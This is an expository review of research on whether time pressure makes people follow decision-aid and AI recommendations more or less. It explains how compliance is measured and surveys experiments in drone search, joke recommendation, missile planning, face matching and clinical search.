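# Time pressure and compliance with decision-support recommendations

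## What time pressure and compliance mean, and how they are measured

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends a decision and leaves the final choice to a person. Border officers use such systems to check faces, some doctors consult them about diagnoses, and engineers have built them for military planners. People in these jobs are often short of time, so researchers in psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether being short of time changes how readily people follow the recommendation.

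An officer at passport control compares a traveller's face with the passport photo, while a screen shows that a facial recognition system has judged them to be the same person. The officer can accept or overrule that judgement. Other travellers are waiting, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger.

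In many experiments, people followed the recommendation more when they had less time. At least one experiment found that they followed it more when they had more time to weigh it, and others found no consistent effect.

Some of this conflict may come from the terms, because researchers use both "time pressure" and "compliance" for several different things.

### Time limits, felt pressure and workload

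A time limit, such as 60 seconds to decide, is part of the officer's task, while time pressure, strictly speaking, is the limit's effect on the officer. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, take this distinction from Lisa Ordóñez and Lehman Benson, who call any deadline a time constraint but call it time pressure only if it causes enough stress that the person feels a need to cope.

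The same time limit can therefore put one person under pressure and not another. Van der Vegt and colleagues planned to give 96 clinicians and final-year medical students 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search the medical literature for the answer to a clinical question. People in an earlier study had taken about 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 minutes, so the team expected the 3-minute limit to create pressure on 84% of questions and the 6-minute limit on half.

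Felt pressure can also change while the stated limit stays the same. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 163 students play a card game in which players learn by trial which of four decks pay off. They told all the students that they had two seconds to pick each card. In one sentence of the instructions, they also told half that this was usually enough time to learn the game, and the other half that it usually was not. Over 100 picks, the first group took an average of 22 more cards from good decks than from bad ones, and the second group took 9 more. The game had no decision aid, so the result concerns performance, not compliance. They also varied the real time available, which had no significant effect, though they doubted that this part of the experiment had worked.

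*Time-pressure perception and decision making* (Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, 2015) compares ratio, difference and relative-difference models of how much pressure a given shortage of time produces. The choice of model matters because someone who needs 60 seconds and gets 40 probably feels much more rushed than someone who needs 300 and gets 280, though both are 20 seconds short.

Workload is the amount of mental work a task demands, whether or not time is limited. It can produce compliance by itself. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that busy people may rely on a system because they have no attention to spare, rather than because they trust it.

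Experiments do not always separate time pressure from workload. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an undated paper from MIT, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed data from 16 people who matched missiles to missions with a tool that could draft a plan on request. Participants had five minutes. In the high-pressure round, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The new orders both shortened the time available and added work, so either could explain a change in how often people used the tool.

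### How experimenters make time short

The simplest way to impose time pressure is a response deadline. In the study by van der Vegt and colleagues, a timer counted down by the minute, a warning appeared 30 seconds before the end, and the software blocked the search screen when time ran out. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), a pair of experiments with an AI aid, used a softer deadline. Each puzzle had a 60-second "recommended time", but participants could keep working after it ended. The timer's digits turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers.

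A short display limits how long people can look at something without limiting how long they can think about it. In a study by Hua and colleagues, 129 online participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then had unlimited time to answer and to consider the system's verdict.

With a total time budget, people must finish a set of cases by a deadline but can divide the time as they choose. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) set such budgets for blocks of face pairs, with on-screen displays to help participants pace themselves. Similar displays in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) showed participants whether they were on course to meet a target of between 2 and 10 seconds per pair. Neither study included a decision aid. Hua and colleagues think a budget may be closer to real identity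 checks than a limit on each face, and they cite earlier work in which a budget harmed performance more than a strict limit on each trial.

A queue adds a reason to hurry, since time spent on one case delays everyone behind it. In a similar task by Swaroop and colleagues, participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens and had to treat as many patients as they could in a shift. The researchers timed each patient as well as the shift, because with a shift timer alone people might relax at the start and rush at the end.

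In the first experiment, 159 online participants each worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers alternately on and off. People who had been through a timed shift kept working fast after the timers disappeared, so the untimed shifts were no longer a clean comparison. The second experiment, with 316 participants, used separate groups for the timed and untimed conditions.

### How people cope with too little time

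Boussemart and colleagues list the responses to time pressure that earlier research had described. People may accelerate, which means doing the same thinking faster. They may filter, giving some information more attention than the rest, or omit some of it altogether. They may also lock into one way of solving the problem, usually a familiar one, even when it is not the best.

Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, argue that people filter information according to its importance. One early experiment found that hurried people concentrated on negative information, and a later one found that they favoured positive information. Maule and Summers explain the difference by noting that different kinds of information mattered in the different tasks. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a workplace example of omission, a study of 34 general practitioners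 in Greece who, under time pressure, asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly.

Locking in occurred among the missile planners studied by Boussemart and colleagues. Several said afterwards that they should have turned to the automated tool when the orders changed, but had felt too pressed for time to think of it.

Maule and Summers also report that some people ignore the deadline. In one experiment, a small subgroup gave all the late answers. Others change their decision rule, picking the option that is best on the most important feature instead of weighing every option on every feature. Acceleration and filtering tend not to occur together, so people seem to favour one or the other. In one experiment, people with a deadline felt both more anxious and more energetic. Maule and Summers' own survey of 220 experienced managers found six strategies in use for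 real decisions at work.

Time pressure could plausibly raise or lower compliance, depending on how the person copes. A hurried officer who filters information might keep the system's recommendation as the most useful item on the screen and skip the details of the face. An officer who has become fixated on comparing noses and ears might hardly glance at the recommendation.

### Following the aid, rightly or wrongly

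Compliance means deciding as the aid recommends, whether or not the aid is right. Many studies call this reliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that it is a behavior rather than a feeling, because a person may follow a system just to save time, without trusting it any more than before.

Suppose the passport officer checks 100 travellers, and the system's recommendation is correct for 90 of them. In other words, its reliability is 90%. These invented numbers show the four possible outcomes:

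| | Aid is right (90 cases) | Aid is wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer follows** | Correct compliance: 75 | Overreliance: 7 |
| **Officer does not follow** | Underreliance: 15 | Correct rejection: 3 |

Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues list automation bias, a tendency to defer to machines, as one explanation for overreliance. The officer's final decision is correct in 78 cases, the 75 plus the 3.

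Following recommendations more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. An officer who accepted every recommendation from this system would make 90 correct decisions out of 100, but only 50 if the system were right half the time.

### Putting a number on compliance

The timing of a recommendation affects what a researcher can measure. In an advice-first procedure, which Swaroop and colleagues call "AI-before", the person sees the recommendation before forming a judgement. In a judgement-first procedure, which they call "AI-after", the person answers alone, then sees the recommendation and may change the answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people followed AI advice when appropriate. Twenty used judgement-first, four used advice-first, and some used both.

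The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. The officer's agreement rate is (75 + 7) / 100, or 82%. It is easy to compute under either procedure, but as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish following the aid from reaching the same decision independently.

Suppose the officer had answered alone first, and 70 of those answers already matched the system's. In 12 of the other 30 cases, the officer then changed to the system's answer. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the officer changes to the system's answer, which here is 12 / 30, or 40%. This makes the officer seem far less compliant than the 82% figure does, although both figures describe the same officer on the same day.

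Overreliance rates need similar care because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose that in 4 of the officer's 7 errors of this kind, the first answer already matched the wrong recommendation, and in the other 3 the officer switched to it.

- Swaroop and colleagues count every final answer that matches a wrong or second-best recommendation. By that method the officer's rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%.
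- *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person first disagreed with the aid. There were 6 such cases with wrong advice, so the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%.
- The formula in Raees and Papangelis divides the 3 switches by all 30 disagreements, which gives 10%.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

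If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the aid suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 45%, the weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person did not change their estimate, and 1 means they adopted the advice entirely. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals the first estimate. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment on time pressure, used a similar score, from 0 for no alignment with the AI to 1 for full alignment.

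Both the switch rate and the weight of advice require an answer given before the advice, which an advice-first procedure does not collect. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead compares people who see the recommendation with a second group who decide without any aid. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the aid's answer on a case, but only 10% of those who saw the recommendation do, the advice reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. This method estimates the behaviour of groups and cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

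### The narrower meaning in alarm research

Researchers who study alarms use the same words differently. For them, compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether the two behaviours are distinct. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, which represented a threat. In some blocks, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated no threat.

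The study measured each person's threshold, which is roughly how much evidence the person wanted before declaring a threat. Blocks without cues gave a baseline threshold. Compliance was the baseline threshold minus the threshold after a red cue, and reliance was the threshold after a green cue minus the baseline. A score of zero meant the cue made no difference to the threshold.

Compliance with red cues was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. Reliance on green cues, however, did depend on the accuracy of the red ones. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, participants showed no reliance on green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. A result about "reliance" in this sense may therefore not carry over to an officer reading a verdict on a screen.

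In what follows, compliance has the wider meaning: an officer complies by accepting "same person" and equally by accepting "different people".

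## The view that less time makes people follow the recommendation more

Accepting a recommendation is usually quicker than working out the answer, so people who are short of time have a reason to accept it. The psychologist Stephen Rice and colleagues tested this idea in a series of experiments that began with a conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

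In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants search for targets in a simulated drone mission with help from a diagnostic aid, a system that judges whether a target is present. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time participants had. Hurried participants were more likely to follow the aid than those with more time. This extra compliance improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but joint performance got worse under time pressure when the aid was unreliable.

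A person who always complies is exactly as accurate as the aid, so more compliance tends to help people who would do worse than the aid on their own and harm people who would do better. Time pressure also makes people worse at searching, so overreliance may not explain all of the accuracy lost with the unreliable aid. The accuracy gained with the reliable aid is stronger evidence that time pressure increases compliance, because hurrying alone would normally reduce accuracy.

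In a separate 2009 paper, Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and were less accurate than the aid alone. People under time pressure complied more and were at least as accurate as the aid. A 2013 follow-up suggested that this benefit appears only when the target is hard to find.

Rice and colleagues thought their results showed that time pressure might reduce underreliance on good automation. This is an odd solution because it works by giving people less time to think. It also requires the employer to know that the aid is better than the people using it. In that case, the employer would need people mainly to catch the aid's rare errors, which they have less chance of doing when hurried.

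### Whether checking is worth the time

Rice's results make sense if people think that checking a recommendation takes time and may not be worth it. Checking can improve a decision only by catching an error the aid has made, and it can make the decision worse if the person overrules a correct recommendation.

Suppose r is the aid's reliability, d is the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects by checking, and f is the share of its correct recommendations that the person wrongly overrules after checking. Compared with accepting everything, checking changes accuracy by this amount:

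gain in accuracy = (1 − r) × d − r × f

Checking pays if the gain is worth more than the time:

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > seconds spent checking × cost of a second

A warehouse worker, for example, may have to decide whether returned goods can go back on sale. A decision aid recommends an answer based on photographs, and the worker can either accept it immediately or spend 20 seconds inspecting the item. A wrong decision costs the company $5, and each second of the worker's time costs 1 cent. By inspecting items, the worker catches 80% of the aid's errors but also overrules one correct recommendation per 100 items.

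With these invented figures, the worker should accept the recommendations of an aid that is 95% reliable and check those of an aid that is 70% reliable:

| Per 100 items | Aid is 95% reliable | Aid is 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the aid makes | 5 | 30 |
| Errors the worker catches by checking | 4 | 24 |
| Correct recommendations the worker overrules | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 3 | 23 |
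| Value of that gain | $15 | $115 |
| Cost of 2,000 seconds of checking | $20 | $20 |
| **Better policy** | **Comply** | **Check** |

Complying with the better aid is worthwhile even though it means the worker gets 95 items right instead of 98, because the three extra correct decisions would not have been worth the effort.

Time pressure can change whether checking is worthwhile by making each second more expensive. On a quiet afternoon, a second might cost half a cent. Checking 100 items would then cost $10, so it would be worth checking even the 95% reliable aid. In the rush before Christmas, when a delay holds up a loaded truck, a second might cost 6 cents. Checking would then cost $120, and the worker would do better to accept everything from the 70% reliable aid, even though this would lead to 23 more mistakes.

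A strict deadline makes checking less effective. Suppose the worker has only 5 seconds for each inspection, and catches one of the better aid's five errors but overrules three of its 95 correct recommendations. The worker gets 93 items right. Accepting every recommendation would give 95, so complying would be better even if the time spent checking didn't matter.

The same arithmetic shows how Rice and Keller's unhurried participants could do worse than their aid. A 95% reliable aid leaves at most 5 errors to catch in 100 cases. Someone who catches all 5 but overrules 6% of the correct recommendations adds more errors than they remove. Checking a reliable aid can therefore easily reduce accuracy, unless the person is very good at telling which recommendations are wrong.

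### Weighing costs or running out of attention

People may feel that checking a recommendation is not worth the effort without consciously calculating it. Another explanation is that they do not weigh the effort at all. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) describes how stress and competing tasks can use up people's mental resources, so that they fall back on intuition when deciding whether to rely on a system.

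The two explanations lead to different expectations about bad aids. People who have too little attention left to judge advice might accept it whether it is good or bad. But if people decide whether checking is worth the time, they should stop checking a good aid well before they stop checking a poor one, as the warehouse worker did.

The earlier 2023 experiment with an AI partner gives some support to the view that people weigh recommendations. Stress affected people's decisions about whether to rely on a highly reliable AI, but had less effect, if any, when the AI was less reliable. Participants' motivation mattered more than stress did. This is only indirect evidence about time pressure, since people can feel stressed for reasons other than a shortage of time.

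The decision times are more directly relevant. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, people generally took longer to reject the AI's advice than to follow it, especially with the more reliable AI. The slowest decisions came from motivated participants under high stress. If overruling an aid takes longer than following it, a person in a hurry will probably overrule it less. But the difference in times could also arise because people disagree with a good aid mostly on difficult cases, which take longer whatever the person decides.

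The drop in performance that Rice found with the unreliable aid has at least two possible explanations. Hurried participants may have followed bad advice because they could no longer think about it, or they may have sensibly decided that a poor aid was still better than a rushed glance at the picture. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to know how well the same participants did when hurried and without an aid.

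### Pressure from a line of customers

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied the pressure of a line of people waiting for service, which is closer to ordinary work. Their experiment also varied the quality of the advice and included groups that received none.

Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. They saw each customer's ratings of four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and then picked the joke they thought the customer would enjoy most from eight others. The experiment ran for five rounds of five minutes, and customers arrived at random times. In the high-load version, a new customer came every 8 seconds on average, or about 37 in a round. Yellow circles down the side of the screen showed the line growing.

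Snyder and colleagues paid participants according to the customer's rating of the joke and the time since the customer had arrived, including any time in line. A customer who got a joke after 23.5 seconds and rated it 6.5 earned the participant 16 cents. Customers still waiting at the end of a round earned the participant nothing. Each second spent checking a recommendation costs the participant more money when the line is longer, because it also delays everyone behind the current customer.

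*Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan article about the research, reports that roughly 400 people took part. Most had an algorithm that could suggest a joke, and the algorithm was better for some of them than for others. They saw its suggestion only if they clicked a button. The suggested joke then became their selection, which they could submit or change.

Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the load was high, and also when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one recommended better jokes and those with the worse one recommended slightly worse jokes. Much as in the drone task, pressure increased compliance, and whether compliance improved decisions depended on the aid.

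In one respect, this study supports the view more strongly than the drone results do. Participants could earn more by being faster or more accurate, so they had to trade one against the other. They chose how long to spend on each customer instead of being cut off after a few seconds, and a longer line led them to use the advice more.

Even so, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported that participants generally relied very little on the algorithm, although relying on it improved their performance. Under high load they relied on it more, but still too little. Teaching people about the algorithm also raised reliance, and abstract descriptions of its benefits worked especially well. An employer with a good aid can therefore explain why it is worth using instead of hurrying people.

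### Why taking advice did not always save time

If people comply to save time, those with an aid should finish sooner. In the joke experiment, participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was the better one. Yet working faster would have benefited participants in every version of the experiment.

A participant can follow advice without saving any time. Suppose someone needs 12 seconds to read a customer's ratings and pick a joke. If they then click for the algorithm's suggestion and spend 3 seconds comparing the two jokes, they take 15 seconds. They may well submit the algorithm's joke and count as having followed the advice, but they would have been quicker without it. Someone who clicks first and submits whatever appears might need only 3 seconds.

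The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes this distinction as a spectrum from consulting an algorithm deliberately to defaulting to it automatically. The participants with high load and the better algorithm moved towards defaulting as the experiment went on, and worked especially quickly in the later rounds. When they used the algorithm, they also served customers faster than the other groups did when using theirs.

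Time pressure could affect both whether a person decides to follow the advice and how long they think before following it. A measure of compliance records only the first. Two workers could follow the same 80% of recommendations, one after careful thought and the other with hardly a glance. Only the second would save much time, but that worker would also be more exposed if the aid began to make mistakes.

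Clare Snyder told the University of Michigan that workers must trust an algorithm before they will take its advice quickly, and that this trust takes time to build. Her co-author Samantha Keppler added that managers should decide whether they want faster or more accurate work. A manager who wants accuracy may prefer that workers pause over each recommendation, even if that cancels the time saved.

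Advice can even add to the work. The IoT M2M Council's *Workplace AI increases humans' workload*, a trade group's summary of another study, reports that a machine's input increases mental effort most when a professional is already pressed for time or multitasking. The cost-of-checking account must therefore include the effort of using the aid. A hurried person may sensibly skip the aid if reading and judging the recommendation takes longer than deciding alone.

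### When people have to ask for the advice

The missile planners studied by Boussemart and colleagues faced this drawback because their tool drafted a plan only on request. The researchers presented the work in April 2009 at the same symposium in Dayton, Ohio, where Rice and colleagues presented the drone results. Boussemart and colleagues also expected people under time pressure to rely more on automation.

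Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission. A good plan also favoured high-priority missions, missiles likely to hit their targets and ships due back in port soon. The automated tool always met the equipment requirements but used only some of the other criteria. Its plans were therefore valid but usually not the best available, and the researchers told participants this during training.

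Boussemart and colleagues analysed data from 16 participants, each of whom completed a normal round and a high-pressure round, in which new orders left 90 seconds to plan again. The researchers sorted the rounds by whether the participant had called the tool never, once, or at least twice. The odds of being in a higher category were about twice as great under high pressure (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half of a group would normally call the tool, doubling the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 would raise that share to two-thirds.

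The interval is wide, as expected with 16 people. It includes effects too small to matter much in practice and effects that more than triple the odds.

Counting calls is also a problem because the high-pressure round contained two planning problems, one before the new orders and one after. A participant who asked for one draft per problem would make two calls in that round and one in the normal round, without being any more willing to use the tool. The researchers found no significant difference in calls between the first three and a half minutes of each round. This makes it unlikely that the high-pressure round was harder from the start, but it does not account for the second planning problem, which gave participants another occasion to ask for help.

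Asking for a draft is not compliance either, because a planner could change the draft or discard it. The study is better evidence that people under time pressure turn to an aid than that they accept its recommendations.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two rounds. The researchers suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to hurt performance, or that the extra use of automation may have made up for the harm. With so few participants, the researchers could also have missed a real difference in either direction.

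Some participants refused to use the tool. They told the researchers afterwards that they did not like relying on an unfamiliar algorithm that the researchers had described as suboptimal, and that they thought they could do better by hand. Most of them also said that learning to use the tool was not worth the effort. The researchers had the impression that these participants suffered most when the orders changed.

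One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer used to planning flights with a computer, took the opposite approach, accepting the tool's plans as good enough and hardly changing strategy under pressure. The best score in the high-pressure round also came from someone who trusted the tool. After the new orders arrived, this participant asked for a fresh plan and changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. This is one person's result, but it shows that a planner can accept most of a draft and still use the remaining seconds to check and improve the part most worth changing.

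Time pressure seems to have reduced use of the aid among the participants who had felt too pressed to think of it. In the joke experiment, the advice button was on the screen with every customer, and participants had many chances to get used to it. The planners had a single short training session and then one sudden emergency. Time pressure may make people use advice more when it is already in front of them, but forget it when they have to seek it out. Boussemart and colleagues thought their participants would have coped better if they had faced the situation before.

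### A habit that lasts after the hurry ends

If people comply only because they have no time to check the recommendation, they should start checking again once they have time. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) tested this prediction in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*.

Seventy-two students at New Mexico State University searched for targets in two sessions with the help of an aid that was 95% reliable. One group worked under time pressure in both sessions, one in neither, one only in the first, and one only in the second.

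Students who were no longer under time pressure in the second session kept complying, although they had more time to overrule the aid. They also performed just as well as the students who were still under time pressure. Rice and colleagues concluded that participants kept complying because they had found it beneficial.

Time pressure may push people into complying at first. As they comply, they learn that the aid is usually right, which gives them a reason to continue that doesn't depend on time pressure. The cost-of-checking account can explain this if people start out with too low an opinion of the aid, because time pressure makes them test that opinion and experience then corrects it.

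Snyder and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2022 version of their joke experiment, where the effect of customer load grew over time. They explained that busy participants had more opportunities to use the algorithm and get feedback about it. Part of the difference between busy and less busy participants may therefore come from practice. An experimenter could separate the effect of practice from that of time pressure by comparing participants after the same number of customers rather than the same number of minutes.

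A lasting habit of complying is useful when the aid is 95% reliable, but it could be harmful if the aid later got worse, for example because a camera became dirty or the enemy changed its camouflage. People who had stopped looking closely might take a long time to notice. The aid in the 2010 experiment stayed reliable throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would lose the habit.

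The habit also complicates experiments in which the same people work both with and without time pressure. If they keep complying after the pressure ends, the two conditions will look more alike than they would with separate groups. Swaroop and colleagues had a related problem when they alternated timed and untimed shifts.

Time pressure may also help by making people more consistent, an explanation that Rice's line of research took up in *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012). For example, a person who knows that an aid is right 95% of the time might follow it in 95% of cases and choose at random which 5% to overrule. They would be right in 95% of the cases where they follow the aid and only 5% of the cases where they overrule it, for an overall accuracy of (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 90.5%. Always following the aid would give them 95%.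 They lose accuracy because they overrule without knowing which recommendations are wrong.

People may behave more consistently under time pressure even when there is no aid. In *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), participants learned from experience to predict one of two outcomes after seeing a cue. In one comparison, time pressure made them choose the more likely outcome more often, and their performance improved. A highly reliable aid's recommendation is also the more likely answer, so hurried people might follow it for that reason rather than because of any special attitude to machines.

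### Limits of the laboratory evidence

All the participants in the 2010 drone-line experiment were students, and most of the missile planners were MIT students. Boussemart and colleagues pointed out that Navy planners are trained officers and might behave differently. The Air Force officer in their sample did work differently from the participants who refused the tool, but one officer is too few to show what officers generally do.

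The tasks were also simpler than most of the jobs they resemble. A student looking for a target in a picture has one question to answer and needs only what is on the screen. A doctor may know something about a patient that the aid does not, which makes checking more valuable, but may also need several minutes to check properly. The laboratory results do not show which of these differences would have the larger effect.

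Participants had little at stake. A poor joke cost them a few cents, and the best missile planner won a $60 gift certificate. In the warehouse example, raising the cost of an error from $5 to $500 would make it worth checking the 95% reliable aid even in the Christmas rush, as long as there was time for a proper inspection. People who fear that a mistake could kill someone or end their career might keep checking under pressure that would lead a student to stop. A strict deadline could still prevent them from checking properly, since it limits what they can check however motivated they are.

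Most of the aids were simulations whose reliability the researchers controlled. Later work is closer to current uses of AI. Hua and colleagues, for example, reported in 2025 that time pressure increased reliance in face matching. The joke experiment appeared in a 2026 journal issue, but its results had already circulated in 2022, before chatbots became common at work.

At work, people also have fewer chances to learn how reliable an aid is. Participants in the joke experiment could see what they had earned from their latest customer. A passport officer may never learn of a wrong match they accepted, but may hear at once about a traveller they wrongly stopped. The officer could therefore come to trust the system's "same person" results too much and its "different people" results too little, however long the queue is.

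## The view that more time makes people follow the recommendation more

In the drone and joke experiments, accepting the advice could save time. When rejecting advice is quicker, people may comply more if they have more time. A person who has already chosen an answer can finish at once by keeping it, but needs time to consider a different answer from a computer. A doctor who agrees with a reminder to vaccinate a patient still has to arrange the vaccination, while dismissing the reminder takes a second.

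### More time to weigh a suggestion

A single deadline limits both the time people have to work on a problem themselves and the time they have to consider the aid's answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these two times separately in a judgement-first procedure, using spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks.

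In a study by Cao and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of the time they had for the first answer depended on the task. Participants tended to keep their first answers, though they had "more agency" when they were more logically engaged in the task.

Extra time might raise compliance because people tend to keep their first answer and need time to revise it. Suppose a passport officer has decided that a traveller matches the photo, and the screen then shows "different people". An officer with two seconds left can do little but confirm that first answer. With twenty seconds, the officer can look at the face again and perhaps find the difference the system detected.

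In an invented example, the officer disagrees with the system about 40 travellers, and the system is right about 20 of them. After reconsidering, the officer switches to the system's answer in 80% of the cases where it is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. If a queue leaves time to reconsider only half the cases, the officer keeps the first answer in the other half.

| 40 disagreements | Time to reconsider half | Time to reconsider all |
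|---|---|---|
| Switches to a correct answer | 8 | 16 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 3 | 6 |
| Switch rate | 27.5% | 55% |
| Correct final decisions | 25 | 30 |

The extra time doubles the switch rate and adds five correct decisions, but it also doubles the number of wrong recommendations the officer adopts. As in the drone task, a less accurate aid would reverse the benefit. If the system were right about only 10 of the 40 travellers, an officer who reconsidered every case would correct 8 mistakes and make 9 new ones.

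### Why disagreement takes time

Later work supports the idea that people need time to deal with advice that contradicts them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. When the AI agreed with their first choice, the second choice took 54% as long as when the AI disagreed.

Problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the analysis controlled for differences between tasks and for the time each participant had spent on the first decision. Each doubling of that time was associated with a 26% increase in the time spent on the second decision, perhaps because unsure participants considered the suggestion more carefully.

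A short deadline would therefore interfere most when a person disagrees with the AI, which is the only time they can switch to its answer. But the decision times do not show how people used the extra seconds. Some may have been persuading themselves to accept the AI's answer, and others may have been looking for reasons to keep their own.

The time needed also depends on what the aid provides. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants took about 41 seconds on average to make an estimate, whether they had no help or only a recommendation. They took about 57 seconds with a recommendation and evidence, and about 56 seconds with evidence alone, so the evidence seems to account for nearly all the extra time. People can accept or ignore a recommendation without much thought when it comes without evidence, so a deadline may do more to change how they use an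 aid that provides evidence.

Preparation can reduce the time people need to check a recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared forms of AI support for pilots who had to choose where to land in an emergency. With one version, many pilots had prepared during normal flight to divert to Casablanca if necessary, and the system confirmed their plan when the emergency came. Pilots who had only a recommendation system received the same advice, but were less prepared and spent considerable time verifying it. They were no faster overall and tended to be slightly slower in two of the three scenarios, though the differences were not statistically significant.

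*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the time to absorb information can matter, although participants used a search engine rather than an aid that recommends an answer. It reports the results of the experiment the team had planned in 2019. In it, 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, then answered them again with the help of a timed search.

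Searching helped much more when participants felt they had enough time:

| Time pressure participants reported | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| Low | 36% | 65% |

Participants who felt hurried corrected fewer of their wrong answers. They also changed more right answers to wrong ones, so they were not simply keeping their first answers. They may have found a relevant article but misread it, or stopped before reaching a better one.

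Question difficulty could account for some of the gap. Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned the time limits at random, but they grouped the results by whether participants said they had enough time. A difficult question can make any limit feel too short and can also lead to more wrong answers. Even before they searched, participants did slightly worse on the questions for which they reported too little time, which suggests that those questions were harder.

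More time to absorb information can lead people to reject a recommendation. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people with more time were more likely to move away from an AI's wrong predictions. A person who looks again at a face may find that the system was right, or that it was wrong.

### Waiting for a slow algorithm

Another way to give people time is to make the algorithm respond more slowly. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, did this in a series of online and in-person experiments with simple visual recognition tasks, comparing separate groups whose algorithms responded at different speeds.

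When the algorithm was slower, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. This is a better result than in the invented example, where the passport officer adopted more recommendations, both good and bad, when given extra time. A delay would therefore increase total compliance at a company with a good algorithm and reduce it at a company with a bad one, and might improve decisions at both.

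Interviews with the in-person participants suggest that the delay helped because people often used it to think about the task, how they had made their own estimate and how the algorithm might be making its estimate. They then compared and reassessed the two processes. The delay gave them a chance to prepare for the advice before they saw it, somewhat like the pilots who had a landing plan before the emergency.

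A slow response can also reduce trust in an algorithm. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. Participants read that an algorithm called StatCast had made a prediction "immediately", for example, or "after a long pause", but did not experience the delay themselves. In some of the studies, other participants read the same descriptions of a human colleague.

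In one study, 486 people imagined that they were forecasting a company's sales and rated the accuracy of predictions from a colleague or an algorithm on a scale from 1 to 7. The colleague's slow predictions scored 4.85 on average and the quick ones 3.34. The algorithm's slow predictions scored slightly lower than its quick ones, at 4.69 compared with 4.91.

Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expect of humans and algorithms. About 81% of participants thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. A person who takes a long time therefore seems to be giving a hard job the effort it needs. Participants thought that a slow algorithm was making more effort too, but this did not make them think it was more accurate. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people may take an algorithm's slowness as a sign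 of a bug.

The effect on algorithms was small in several of the studies and did not always appear. In two experiments with 100 people each, the researchers described some predictions as easy and others as very difficult. Speed had no significant effect on ratings of the algorithm in either experiment. Across people and algorithms combined, participants rated difficult predictions as more accurate when they were slow than when they were fast.

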